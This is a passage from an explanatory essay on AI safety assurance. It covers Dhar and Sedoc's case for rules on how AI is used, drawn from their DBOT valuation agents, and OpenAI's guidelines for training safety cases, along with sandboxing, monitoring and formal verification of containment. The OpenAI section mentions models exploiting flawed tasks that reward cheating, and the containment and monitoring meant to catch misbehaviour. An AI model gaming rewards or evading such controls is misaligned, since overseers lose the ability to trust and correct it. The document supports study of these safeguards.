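The paper also gives requirements for turning raw text into suitable training data, but no finished algorithm, and it only partly solves the problem of a network that holds beliefs it can't express in words. Because the paper states these gaps openly, its proposal is easier to assess than a general claim of safety. The theorem replaces the hard question of whether training will produce a dangerous system with two others that nobody can yet answer.

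### Rules on use

In *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) say they think hard guarantees from the technology are "practically impossible". They want governments and companies to regulate how people use AI systems instead. Their view comes from building DBOT, a group of AI agents that imitates their colleague Aswath Damodaran, an expert on valuing shares. Damodaran gives the same valuation each time if no new information arrives, but DBOT's valuations vary, and the developers couldn't eliminate the variation. About two thirds of the valuations are within roughly 7% of the average.

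Dhar and Sedoc propose that each use of AI have a stated tolerance for such variation, strict in finance or mental health and looser in house design. An AI companion might also have to verify users' ages and detect when someone is at risk.

One system's variability is weak evidence that guarantees are impossible. A system can vary and still have a hard limit on its output, as the capped dosing program does, and a consistent system can give the same wrong answer every time. A tolerance like DBOT's is also weak evidence about rare failures. If its valuations followed a bell curve, about one in twenty would be more than 14% from the average, and very large errors may be more common in practice than a bell curve implies.

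The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a tolerance that a regulator can enforce is a specification, and somebody has to show that a system meets it. For most uses today, that evidence will come from testing. Rules on use have the advantage that they can apply now, to systems that nobody knows how to prove anything about.

### What developers' safety cases rely on

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

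A Chinese news report, 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training and mentions no theorem. Under the guidelines, developers should review training data and fix flawed tasks that reward cheating. They should also isolate models in secure sandboxes, keep records that nobody can alter, and monitor for known kinds of misbehaviour. If staff don't respond to a priority alarm in time, training stops automatically. Another team member writes a report looking for flaws in the safety case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

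OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of defence that include alignment training, sandboxes, safeguards that block harmful use, and monitoring. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases its risk assessments on evaluations, outside research, expert advice and monitoring after release. Anthropic's policy, as *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes it, centres on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, with approval by executives and review by outsiders. None of these accounts describes a safety argument that relies on a theorem about debate, interactive proofs or training.

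*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without the practice behind it. They tend to write a justification once a system exists, whereas other safety-critical industries use the safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism, since they require the argument before training starts or continues.

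In such a safety case, theorems may be easiest to prove about the software around the model. The Singapore Consensus suggests formally verifying containment measures and the code that AI systems write. A sandbox is an ordinary program with a short specification, such as "no data leaves except through this channel", and engineers can design it to be checkable. A proof of that property would hold whatever the model inside did, as long as the sandbox's hardware and operators behaved as the proof assumed.
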